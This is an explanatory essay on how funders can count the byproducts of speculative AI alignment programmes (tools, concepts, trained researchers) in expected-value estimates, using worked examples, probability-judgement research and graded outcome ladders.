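# Counting byproducts in expected-value estimates of speculative alignment research

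## What an expected-value estimate of a research moonshot contains

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. On its research team's page, *Alignment*, the AI company Anthropic describes the work as understanding the risks of AI models and finding ways to keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless. Much of this research makes modest improvements to existing models. Some programmes have far more ambitious goals, such as fully explaining how a neural network produces its behaviour, and will probably not reach them. A moonshot is a research programme with a low probability of reaching a very valuable goal.

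A moonshot's headline outcome is the success its founders set out to achieve. A byproduct is something useful that the programme produces whether or not it reaches that outcome, such as a software tool, a concept or a trained researcher. Funders who compare moonshots with one another, or with safer work, often estimate each programme's expected value, and the result can depend heavily on how they treat byproducts. Leaving byproducts out may make the estimate too low, while adding them carelessly may lead to double counting, where the same benefit is included more than once under different names or at different stages.

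Several large alignment programmes have recently changed their aims, which has also changed the status of their earlier work. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, long pursued a complete understanding of their mechanisms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the previous year the team had shifted much of its effort to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a similar move at Google DeepMind away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

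The British research agency ARIA went further with Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical assurance for AI systems. It cancelled one of the programme's technical areas, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, and expanded the area devoted to tools. In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency attributes the change to the rapid advance of frontier AI. ARIA (2025) promised to release the resulting toolkit, which helps people and AI systems write code with machine-checked proofs of correctness, as open source. The toolkit was one of several components in the original plan and is now the programme's main product. An initial estimate based only on the programme's final goal would have given the toolkit no value of its own.

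### Expected value

The expected value of a decision is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value. With n outcomes, probabilities p₁ to pₙ and values V₁ to Vₙ, it is

EV = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₙVₙ

Cold Takes' *Expected Value*, an essay by the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, illustrates this with a scratch-off lottery ticket. The ticket has an 80% chance of being worth nothing, a 15% chance of being worth $1, a 4.9999% chance of $10 and a 0.0001% chance of $100,000. The $1 prize contributes 15 cents to the expected value, the $10 prize about 50 cents and the jackpot 10 cents, so the ticket is worth about 75 cents. (Karnofsky gives 85 cents, which is an addition error.) Someone who counted only the jackpot would value the ticket at 10 cents.

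The sum works because exactly one of the four outcomes will happen, so their probabilities add up to 100%. It also has to include bad outcomes, with negative values. *Expected value*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, opens with the example of a free beer that almost nobody would drink because it has a 1% chance of containing poison.

Expected value does not reflect how widely the outcomes are spread. A 10% chance of saving 100 people, a 20% chance of saving 50 and a certainty of saving 10 all have an expected value of 10 lives. Karnofsky's simplest defence of disregarding the spread is that the actual total comes very close to the expected total over a large number of independent bets. A funder with hundreds of grants is nearer to that situation than a funder with a single moonshot. 80,000 Hours warns that explicit estimates often go wrong, because errors in the model and missing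 factors can make them far too optimistic.

### Why funders accept probable failure

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, wrote in 2016 that it was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. It calls this policy hits-based giving, in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures, as in venture capital. In the example that Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* still uses, a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 premature deaths is exactly as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing.

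### The simplest formula

That example has only two outcomes, and one of them is worth zero. In such a case the long sum shrinks to a single product:

expected value = probability of success × value of success

*Expected Value* (EA Handbook, 2022), an introduction for newcomers to effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), defined expected value as likelihood times value. A reader, John Walker, objected that this wording leaves out the need to add up the products across all possible outcomes. He pointed out that the handbook's own example, a 50% chance of winning a $1 coin, hides the problem. The single product gives the correct value of 50 cents only because losing the toss is worth nothing.

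Professional funders use the short formula too. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) describes the estimate behind a grant for a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, as an additional treatment for tuberculosis. Staff valued success at 54 billion "Open Phil dollars", a unit equal to the benefit of giving one dollar to someone earning $50,000 a year. They put the probability of success at 40% and the full cost of getting the drug into use at $7 million. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives a return of about 3,000 times the cost, above the funder's minimum of roughly 2,000.

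The same grant also paid for work on a new sweat-based test for tuberculosis, whose value Open Philanthropy acknowledged leaving out of its estimate. The omission did not affect the decision, because including the test could only have raised a figure that was already high enough. It also looks small beside the uncertainty in the main inputs. More than a year later, staff thought that 30% would have been a better probability, and that the grant would bring the treatment into use about three years sooner rather than one. For a programme close to the minimum, though, such an omission could determine whether it is funded. Open Philanthropy does consider some of these benefits outside the calculation, including expertise and infrastructure in young fields, where the direct effects may come years later and be hard to trace to any one project.

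More elaborate models can have the same gap. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a model for research problems whose difficulty nobody knows. In its simplest version, the benefit of an extra dollar is

p × B / (R × ln(y/z))

Here B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is current yearly spending on the problem, z is total spending so far, and p is the probability that somebody has solved the problem by the time total spending reaches y. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt tried a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year and a 50% chance of a solution by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold, which gave $22 of benefit for each dollar spent. One of the model's stated assumptions is that the solution arrives all at once, so a better magnet or a new simulation method produced before then would add nothing to the $22.

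The short formula also omits harm. A comment on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a post that applies venture-capital ideas to giving, illustrates this with the metaphor of prospecting for gold. A prospector can at worst find no gold, but a research funder can leave the world worse off than if the money had not been spent, by paying for dangerous experiments or intensifying a race between AI laboratories. Coefficient Giving therefore asks how much damage a project could do if it were badly misguided, as well as how much good it would do if everything went right.

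### The difference that extra money makes

Whatever the formula, a funder needs to know the marginal value of a programme, which is the difference that the extra money or researcher under consideration would make. *Thinking at the Margin*, an entry in the *EA Concept* series, explains this with water and diamonds. Water as a whole is worth far more than diamonds because everyone would die without it, but where water is plentiful, one more gallon is worth far less than one more diamond.

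Much of the marginal value of research comes from getting results sooner. When Open Philanthropy estimated the value of its tuberculosis grant, it assumed that somebody would have run the trial eventually, so it counted only one year of earlier use of the new treatment. In Cotton-Barratt's model, the value of an extra dollar likewise depends on how much sooner the solution comes. The same reasoning applies to byproducts such as training, which adds less value if the researcher would otherwise have learned the same skills elsewhere.

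Funders then divide the expected benefit by the cost to compare programmes of different sizes. According to Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness*, a near-certain return of 3,000 times the cost and a 10% chance of 30,000 times the cost would both meet its minimum. The funder also concedes that such models can undervalue benefits that are hard to quantify, such as those of basic research.

### A running example

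A hypothetical alignment programme costs $20 million and has a 2% chance of reaching its headline outcome, which would reduce existential risk by 100 basis points. All the numbers are invented for easy arithmetic, not realism. Existential risk is the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so success would lower a risk of 10%, for example, to 9%. The example leaves out possible harms and treats the whole $20 million as the extra money under consideration.

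The short formula gives 2% × 100 = 2.0 basis points. Divided by the cost, that is 0.1 basis points per million dollars.

The programme's supporters find this unfair. They argue that even if the programme fails, it will leave a software tool that other safety teams can use, concepts that will help people think about the problem, and a group of trained researchers. They put the tool at 0.5 basis points, the concepts at 0.5 and the researchers at 1.0, and add all three to the headline figure.

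| Part of the estimate | Expected reduction in risk (basis points) | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Headline outcome (2% × 100) | 2.0 | 0.100 |
| Tool | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Concepts | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Trained researchers | 1.0 | 0.050 |
| Supporters' total | 4.0 | 0.200 |

Counting the byproducts doubles the estimate. A funder that requires 0.15 basis points per million dollars would reject the programme based on the headline figure but fund it based on the supporters' total.

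Unlike the prizes on the lottery ticket, the outcomes in this table can occur together. A project can produce the tool, the concepts and the researchers, with or without the headline success. The expected value of the total is still the sum of the rows' expected values, even if the rows depend on one another, provided that no benefit is counted in more than one row.

### Four views and four questions

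People who think about research funding disagree about what to do with the supporters' extra 2.0. Their positions fall roughly into four views:

- Only the intended success should count. The estimate stays at 2.0, and the byproducts play no part in the case for the programme.
- Outcomes should be graded. A longer list of exclusive outcomes, running from full success through degrees of partial success to nothing at all, replaces the choice between success and failure. The byproducts then form part of the value of each outcome in which they occur.
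- Failed and unfinished research needs its own account. The funder records separately what a programme leaves behind when it stops short of its goal, including what other people can learn from it.
- Byproducts should be judged and not calculated. The funder weighs them alongside the number without adding them to it, as Open Philanthropy did when it decided on a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on alignment.

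Four questions divide these views, and each of them bears on particular figures in the table.

Two rows overlap when they include the same benefit. If the tool matters mainly because it helps the programme reach its goal, the headline's 2.0 may already include part of the tool's 0.5.

The estimate also includes any value that remains after failure. The programme misses its goal in 98 cases out of 100, and the concepts its researchers developed for one approach may or may not be useful to anyone once that approach has failed.

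Byproducts can decay in value as methods and AI systems change. A tool built for today's models may work poorly on models three years from now. The supporters' figures do not include how long each byproduct stays useful.

The supporters' estimate has no row for information. A failed programme can produce evidence that its approach does not work, called learned infeasibility, which may spare later funders the expense of trying it again. The worth of this evidence is its value of information, the expected improvement in later decisions from having it. Correcting for overlap, failure and decay would tend to lower the supporters' 4.0, while including information could raise it.

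## The view that only the intended success should count

A funder who counts only the intended success values the running example at 2.0 basis points and turns it down. Expected-value arithmetic does not require this rule, but there is a serious case for it. A funder can estimate the value of the intended success with some care even when nobody knows how hard the problem is, and has several reasons to distrust the value that supporters add for byproducts.

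### Estimating a headline when the difficulty is unknown

Owen Cotton-Barratt's model, the source of the figure of $22 per dollar for fusion research, is a good example of a careful headline estimate. Cotton-Barratt supposes that every problem has a fixed difficulty D, measured in money or researcher-years, and that the problem is solved completely once spending reaches D and not at all before then. Because nobody knows D beforehand, the chance of having succeeded rises gradually with spending.

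The model is for problems whose difficulty is uncertain even to the nearest factor of ten. For these, Cotton-Barratt suggests treating every doubling of difficulty between a lower limit x and an upper limit y as equally likely. On a logarithmic scale the distribution is a rectangle, so Cotton-Barratt calls this the box model. The chance of a solution by the time total spending reaches z is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

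Suppose that x is $1 billion and y is $1,000 billion, a range of about ten doublings. Each doubling of total spending then adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success, so going from $1 billion to $2 billion is as promising as going from $100 billion to $200 billion. If z has already gone on the problem without success, and p is the chance of a solution by the time spending reaches y, the chance that one more dollar solves it is

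p / (z × ln(y/z))

To turn this chance into a value, Cotton-Barratt calculates how much sooner an extra dollar would bring the solution. In a year when the whole field spends R, it brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year, which is worth B/R if a solution brings benefits of B a year. The model then weights this gain by the chance of a solution in each future year and adds up the results. If spending grows steadily, the growth rate cancels out, because faster growth makes a solution more likely in any given year but also makes one dollar a smaller share of later budgets. The result is the formula behind the fusion estimate, p × B / (R × ln(y/z)).

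Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, notes that this resembles an informal method that 80,000 Hours and the charity evaluator GiveWell have used to choose between causes. B corresponds to the scale of a problem, 1/R to its neglectedness and p/ln(y/z) to its tractability. The problem's difficulty is the hardest input to guess, but it has the least effect on the answer. If a 50% chance of fusion required 1,000 times present resources instead of 100 times, the answer would fall from $22 to about $14, and if it required only ten times, the answer would rise to about $43. A hundredfold disagreement about difficulty therefore changes the result by a factor of about three.

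Cotton-Barratt assumes that the solution arrives all at once, and ignores partial progress, because a research question may break up into smaller ones of which a single one contains nearly all the difficulty. Answering the others then helps very little. (Cotton-Barratt uses another model for fields made up of many separate problems.) This argument is a good reason to give little credit for being halfway to a fusion reactor. It does not apply to a magnet from a fusion laboratory that hospitals can use in scanners, because the magnet's value to hospitals does not depend on fusion.

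The full version of the model does include one side benefit. Cotton-Barratt notes that if extra money today helps to solve the problem sooner, other funders can later spend their money on something else. For fusion, this benefit is worth only about 14 cents, compared with $22 from solving the problem sooner, assuming that spending grows at 5% a year, the interest rate is 3% and freed money is worth 80 cents on the dollar.

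The model also gives credit for unfinished work. Every dollar counts towards D, no matter who spends the last one, so a programme that ends before solving the problem still brings the solution closer. This assumes that later researchers can build on what earlier ones learned. A funder who uses the formula and then adds a separate row for concepts that will help later researchers solve the same problem would count those concepts twice.

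More recent theory still treats success as a single event. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone dividing a fixed budget of effort among approaches of unknown quality. Work on the good approaches produces success at a rate that depends on how hard the problem turns out to be.

### When the headline dwarfs everything else

If the expected value of the intended success is large enough, byproducts hardly matter. Suppose fusion research also produced a dollar's worth of magnets and simulation methods for every dollar spent, a respectable return for most research. Including them would raise the estimate from $22 to $23 per dollar spent. Cotton-Barratt expects the model's assumptions to introduce errors of up to a factor of two or three, so a correction of less than 5% would be negligible by comparison. Staff would use their time better by checking p and B than by valuing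 magnets.

The stakes are far higher for existential risk than for cheap electricity, but this strengthens the argument only against byproducts that serve a different goal from the headline. The byproducts of an alignment programme often serve the same goal. In the running example, the tool is valuable because it also lowers the chance of a catastrophe. If humanity's future is worth a thousand times more than the funder thought, the headline and the tool both become a thousand times more valuable, and their ratio stays the same.

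### Buying the byproducts directly

Another objection to counting byproducts is that a speculative project may be an expensive way to get them. A funder could instead pay engineers to build a software tool, or fund fellowships to train more researchers.

Suppose that separate projects could produce the running example's tool, concepts and researchers for $5 million. The funder could then reject the moonshot and still have all three, so the moonshot's byproducts save the funder only $5 million. At the funder's minimum return of 0.15 basis points per million dollars, that saving is worth 0.75 basis points, much less than the 2.0 that the supporters claim. The estimate for the whole programme becomes 2.75 basis points, below the 3.0 that a $20 million programme needs to meet the minimum.

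This is a strong argument for limiting the credit for byproducts, but it does not justify giving them none, since 0.75 is still more than a third of the headline figure. It also assumes that the separate projects are possible. That is true for a tool that engineers can build to a specification, but not for a concept that researchers will only think of while trying to solve a problem that existing concepts do not fit.

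### Lists are easy to pad

Supporters can always think of one more benefit. Beyond the tool, the concepts and the researchers, a programme might produce datasets, workshops, professional contacts and public interest, and each could be added to the estimate as a small positive number. Psychologists have found that dividing a possibility into parts can inflate people's estimates even when nobody is trying to mislead.

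The main account of this is Tversky and Koehler's (1994) support theory, which holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Describing an event in more detail, which psychologists call unpacking it, generally raises its judged probability. For example, one group of participants put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others judged cancer, heart attack and other natural causes separately and gave 18%, 22% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

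Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, state the theory as a formula. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that a person has in mind. Suppose that "homicide" has a support of 2 and the alternatives have 8, which gives a probability of 20%. If "homicide by an acquaintance or a stranger" brings more cases to mind and has a support of 3, the probability rises to 27%, although the event is the same.

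Experts are also prone to this. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that added appendicitis and two other diagnoses. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Doctors with the long list gave the same set of possibilities a total of 69%, and put gastroenteritis at 16% instead of 31%.

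In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each judged the probability of only one of four mutually exclusive outcomes. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that, which add up to 164%. When medical students in Toronto judged only whether the patient would survive his hospital stay or die during it, their averages added up to 99%. This result favours the view that only the intended success should count, because that view also divides the outcomes into two, success and failure.

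The inflation can affect every estimate in a list at once. Koehler and colleagues asked 115 people at Stanford how likely it was that a student was majoring in each of four subjects, given one course the student had taken. The student was certain to be majoring in exactly one of them, yet all but 7 people gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The totals were higher when the course was typical of all four subjects. A glowing description of a talented team might similarly raise the estimate for every byproduct in a grant proposal.

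Longer lists also tend to do worse. *Medicine in words and numbers*, a survey that used three medical cases, found totals above 100% in all of them, with a larger excess when the list of diagnoses was longer. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a mathematical model of probability judgement, offers an explanation. In this model, people imagine N examples of what might happen and then shade their answer towards the middle of the scale. The shading adds a fixed amount to each separate judgement, so M parts judged one by one exceed the judgement of the whole by

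(M − 1) × α / (N + 2α)

where α is the strength of the shading. With ten examples and an α of 1, every additional part adds about 8 percentage points.

### How far the experiments apply to byproducts

Unpacking does not always raise estimates. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, gave 162 students questions such as how likely it was that a cheerful eight-year-old hated some types of pets. The average answer was 56.2 when the questions gave no examples, 57.3 when they named typical examples, such as tarantulas, and 44.6 when they named unlikely ones, such as horses. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*. A weak item can therefore make a list less convincing, and supporters who pad a proposal with public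 interest and professional contacts may be harming their own case.

However, varied examples seem to raise probability estimates. In four experiments with 1,115 participants, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai found that people gave higher probabilities to descriptions with varied examples than to descriptions with similar ones (*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*). A tool, a set of concepts and a group of people make a varied list. The paper also cites earlier work in which the choice of examples affected estimates of time and spending.

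Listing the ways an outcome could happen can make it seem more likely, but giving a separate probability for each can make it seem less likely. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told 376 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite, then asked them to mark how likely this was on a scale without numbers. People who saw only the total gave an average answer equivalent to 56.2 out of 100. Those who also saw the names of seven kinds of flea averaged 61.1, while those who saw a separate probability for each kind, such as 8%, averaged 47.9. A second experiment, about turmeric's effects on the immune system, found that separate probabilities also made a benefit seem less likely, although the reduction was smaller.

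Readers of the supporters' table seem unlikely to undervalue the programme in the way this result might suggest, because the table gives a total as well as a number for each byproduct. In a later replication, *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, the effect was strong among participants who did not mention the stated total when explaining their answers and absent among those who did. More importantly, a funder who adds up the rows is not relying on an overall impression, so any excess in a row goes into the sum, as it did with the 164% in Tel Aviv.

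Those physicians' answers were visibly wrong because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%. Byproducts can occur together, so their total has no such limit, and a funder cannot tell from a total of 2.0 or 5.0 basis points alone that it is too high. The experiments do not show how large the excess would be for benefits measured in basis points, but they give a funder reason to suspect any total that grows whenever someone splits a row in two.

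The same research also weighs against counting only the intended success. The doctors with the short list gave too little weight to the possibilities covered by "none of the above", compared with colleagues who saw some of them listed. A funder who divides a moonshot's possible outcomes into "success" and "everything else" is in a similar position. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking broad categories and comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. For a funder, that would mean listing the safer programme's byproducts as carefully as the moonshot's.

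### What the rule leaves out

Two programmes might each cost $20 million and have a 2% chance of lowering existential risk by 100 basis points. One keeps its work secret and disbands if it fails. The other, even if it fails, leaves behind the tool, concepts and trained researchers from the running example. A funder who counts only the intended success must value them equally, although almost anyone would choose the second.

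The lower the chance of success, the larger the share of the value that this rule misses. If the prize stays at 100 basis points and the supporters' 2.0 for byproducts is taken at face value, the figures are:

| Chance of success | Headline only (basis points) | With byproducts (basis points) | Share of the total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0 | 52.0 | 4% |
| 10% | 10.0 | 12.0 | 17% |
| 2% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 50% |
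| 0.5% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 80% |

A defender of the rule could answer that long shots usually have bigger prizes. If the prize grew to 400 basis points as the chance fell to 0.5%, the headline would still be worth 2.0 basis points and the share missed would stay at 50%. However, a programme can't remove more existential risk than there is, which limits the prize. If the total risk is 10%, or 1,000 basis points, a programme with a 0.1% chance of success has a headline worth at most 1.0 basis point.

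Counting only the intended success works well when that success alone is valuable enough to meet the funder's minimum, since adding benefits cannot reverse the decision to fund. The running example falls short by 1.0 basis point, so the decision depends on whether at least half of the 2.0 basis points that supporters attribute to byproducts is real.

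## The view that outcomes should be graded

A funder who grades outcomes includes byproducts in the value of each outcome instead of giving them separate rows. The funder can write the outcomes as a ladder, which is a short list of mutually exclusive outcomes from best to worst, or as a continuous distribution over how much the programme reduces risk. Either form gives a correct expected value if the funder handles the probabilities properly. Both depend on the assumption that partly solving alignment has part of the value of solving it, which is much less certain than the arithmetic.

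### A ladder of outcomes

Suppose that another hypothetical programme, separate from the running example, has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Reduction in risk (basis points) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete solution | 2% | 100 | 2.00 |
| Method that works only on weaker AI systems | 8% | 10 | 0.80 |
| Useful remains only, such as tools and trained people | 50% | 1.2 | 0.60 |
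| Nothing of use | 40% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Total | 100% | | 3.40 |

Exactly one of these outcomes will happen, so we can calculate the expected value as we did for the lottery ticket. The two middle outcomes contribute 1.40 basis points, about two-fifths of the total. If the programme costs $20 million, its return is 0.17 basis points per million dollars, which meets the funder's minimum of 0.15. Counting only the complete solution would give 0.10. Evaluators of energy research similarly use decision trees with a branch for each possible result.

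The supporters in the running example added their byproducts at full value, without asking how often the programme would fail to produce them. Filling in a ladder requires estimating how often the programme leaves nothing useful, which here is 40% of cases. A total probability above 100%, like the Tel Aviv physicians' 164%, would also be obvious, and a supporter who thinks of another good outcome has to take its probability from an existing rung. The values have no such check, so an enthusiast can still write 3 where 1.2 would be fair.

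### Counting each rung once

Researchers often describe a programme's prospects in terms of milestones. They might say that this one has a 60% chance of producing at least something useful, a 10% chance of producing at least a method for weaker systems, and a 2% chance of a complete solution. All of that agrees with the table. The mistake is to multiply these chances by the full value of each rung:

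60% × 1.2 + 10% × 10 + 2% × 100 = 0.72 + 1.00 + 2.00 = 3.72

This sum is 0.32 basis points too high because it counts some value twice. A complete solution is worth 100 basis points in total, but the sum adds another 10 for the method for weaker systems and 1.2 for the byproducts. When the research yields only the method for weaker systems, the sum again adds 1.2 for byproducts to the method's 10.

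The remedy is to multiply the chance of reaching each rung by its increment, the amount by which its value exceeds that of the rung below:

| Milestone | Chance of reaching at least this rung | Increment (basis points) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful remains | 60% | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Method for weaker systems | 10% | 8.8 | 0.88 |
| Complete solution | 2% | 90 | 1.80 |
| Total | | 100 | 3.40 |

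If the lowest rung has value V₀ and the rungs above it have values V₁ to Vₙ, the expected value is V₀ plus the sum from k = 1 to n of P(at least rung k) × (Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁).

The error grows with the number of rungs. Suppose someone splits "useful remains only" into a good version, with a 20% chance and a value of 1.8, and a poor version, with a 30% chance and a value of 0.8. Together they still contribute 0.60, so the correct total stays at 3.40. But multiplying each rung's full value by the chance of reaching it now gives 4.02 instead of 3.72.

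### A continuous distribution

Research results rarely fall into four distinct groups. A funder who wants to account for intermediate results can replace the groups with a probability distribution, which takes three steps to build.

The funder starts with the chance that the programme leaves nothing of use, again 40%. The next step is to choose a shape for the remaining 60%. A common choice for quantities that are usually small and occasionally huge is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the result follows a bell curve. Two judgements then fix the curve. The funder might decide that, if the programme leaves anything useful, the median reduction in risk is 1.2 basis points and there is a one-in-twenty chance of more than 30. The spread of the logarithm, σ, is then

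σ = ln(30/1.2) / 1.645 = 1.96

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its 95th percentile. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median times e^(σ²/2), which here is about 8.1 basis points. Multiplying by 60% gives an expected value of 4.9.

A computer can reach the same figure by sampling. It records zero in 40% of its draws, takes a random value from the lognormal distribution in the rest, and averages the results. (The think tank Rethink Priorities has published a model that instead draws success as all or nothing.) Sampling is unnecessary for a case this simple, but it is convenient for multiplying several uncertain quantities, such as the number of teams that will use a tool and how much it will help each one. It needs many draws, since the average would typically miss the true 4.9 by about 1.3 basis points with 1,000 draws and by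 about 0.4 with 10,000.

The rare large results dominate the mean. In this example, the best 5% of the useful results provide 62% of the expected value. The judgement about the 95th percentile therefore matters enormously, even with the median unchanged:

| 95th percentile of useful results (basis points) | Expected value | Expected value if no result can exceed 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
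| 30 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| 60 | 12.2 | 5.6 |

A funder may have good evidence for the median, from similar projects that produced a modest tool or a few papers, but almost none for the 95th percentile. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so part of its mean comes from results better than a complete solution. The last column removes these by capping outcomes at 100 basis points, and the expected value still more than doubles between the first row and the last. A funder who grades outcomes therefore still has to guess the chance of a very large success.

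### Why a field of many problems gives graded results

A field such as a branch of science contains many separate problems, whereas Cotton-Barratt's fusion estimate concerns a single problem. Cotton-Barratt argues that the benefits achieved in such a field tend to grow with the logarithm of the resources spent, so each doubling of resources adds about the same benefit.

The argument depends on three assumptions: that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best.

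A hypothetical field has thirty equally valuable problems. Ten cost about $1 million each to solve, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each, so the three groups cost about $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. If researchers solve the cheapest problems first and stop after the second group, they gain two-thirds of the benefit for about a tenth of what it would cost to solve all thirty.

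Researchers do not always know which problems are easiest. With perfect knowledge, they would start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of resources, but with no knowledge they might spread their resources equally over all of them. Cotton-Barratt finds roughly logarithmic returns in both cases, though they diminish more slowly with equal spreading. In a spreadsheet example with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, equal spreading solves 16 problems with 200 units of resources and 58 with 1,000. The return on an extra unit is about a quarter as large at 1,000 units as at 200, whereas it would be a fifth as large if returns were exactly logarithmic.

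Some historical evidence supports this pattern. As Cotton-Barratt notes, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries had grown in a straight line while resources had grown exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Approvals of new drugs in the United States have also risen roughly in a straight line despite exponentially growing resources, although other explanations are possible. The rule is less reliable at the start and end of a field. Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted first-rate contributors, found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones, where returns diminish more slowly. Alignment is young enough that the square-root pattern may fit it better.

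Logarithmic returns also give a way to value extra spending. If resources for medical research grow by 3% a year and the research adds six months of healthy life expectancy every decade, each 3% increase in resources adds about 0.6 months. To find the marginal value of a grant, a funder would compare future progress with and without it.

If alignment is a field of this kind, a programme that misses its main goal will probably have solved some smaller problems on the way, so an estimate should give the middle rungs some probability. The third assumption is the doubtful one, because in the four-rung example a complete solution is worth ten times as much as a method for weaker systems. Cotton-Barratt suggests using the single-problem model, or a hybrid of the two, when one discovery is much larger than the rest. A hybrid seems right for many moonshots, with logarithmic returns for the tools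 and partial methods and a separate all-or-nothing chance of reaching the main goal.

### Published scales of alignment difficulty

The best-known graded scales in alignment measure the difficulty of the problem rather than a programme's progress on it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient to prevent catastrophe. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI.

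Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher, drew a less formal version with landmarks such as building a steam engine and solving P versus NP, a famous problem in computer science. Sammy Martin expanded it in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), where each level is the technique that would be sufficient to align transformative AI:

- At level 1, AI systems behave well by default, without special training.
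- At levels 2 and 3, training on feedback is enough. The feedback comes from people at level 2, with additional feedback from AI systems at level 3.
- At levels 4 to 6, people need help to supervise AI systems. They first use AI to extend their oversight, then use it to research better oversight, and finally add tools for inspecting what happens inside the systems.
- At level 7, researchers have to study misalignment through experiments on potentially catastrophic systems.
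- At levels 8 and 9, experiments no longer suffice. Researchers need a theory developed in advance or a replacement for deep learning, the method behind current AI.
- At level 10, alignment is impossible.

The scale is ordinal, so it ranks the levels without measuring the distances between them. Martin suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. The definition of "sufficient" also matters, because it could mean that a technique works on arbitrarily powerful systems, or only on systems powerful enough to reduce the remaining risk, for example by doing alignment research safely. A follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, makes this more precise with High Impact Tasks, the work that an aligned system would have to be able to do.

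Neither Anthropic nor Martin attaches probabilities or basis points to the levels, so a funder would have to add both. The increments rule applies here too. Suppose existing techniques are sufficient up to level 5, and a programme has a 10% chance of producing one that is sufficient at level 6. If the funder thinks there is a 15% chance the true difficulty is exactly level 6, the programme has a 1.5% chance of making the difference. Crediting it with every world at level 6 or lower would include worlds that existing techniques already cover.

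### Whether partial alignment has partial value

In the four-rung example, a method for weaker systems is worth 10 basis points, a tenth of the value of a complete solution. Whether that estimate is right depends on how much partial progress reduces risk.

In the smooth case, every improvement makes AI somewhat safer. A method that works on weaker systems prevents accidents involving those systems, and people can use those systems for research on stronger ones. Martin lists other ways aligned systems could reduce the remaining risk, including improving cyberdefence and exposing misaligned behaviour in other AIs. If these benefits are real, 10 basis points may be reasonable.

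In the threshold case, progress is worth little until it is sufficient. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay responding to Olah's comparison, illustrates this with the history of steam power. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and other inventors improved the design over the following decades. In 1769, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle without brakes and is said to have crashed it into a wall. Pumps stay in one place, so seventy years of working with them had given nobody a reason to invent brakes. Similarly, a method that has worked on every weaker AI may lack something that only matters for a far more capable one, and there may be no chance to fix it after the first failure.

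One commenter objected that developers will probably reach superintelligence by scaling up systems they already know, after training many smaller versions. A new problem could appear at any step without being likely at each one. The disagreement is about how similar the last system will be to the ones before it, and experience with weaker systems cannot settle it.

If the method for weaker systems is worth nothing, the ladder's total falls from 3.40 to 2.60, below the 3.0 needed for funding. The decision therefore depends on whether the method is worth at least 5 basis points.

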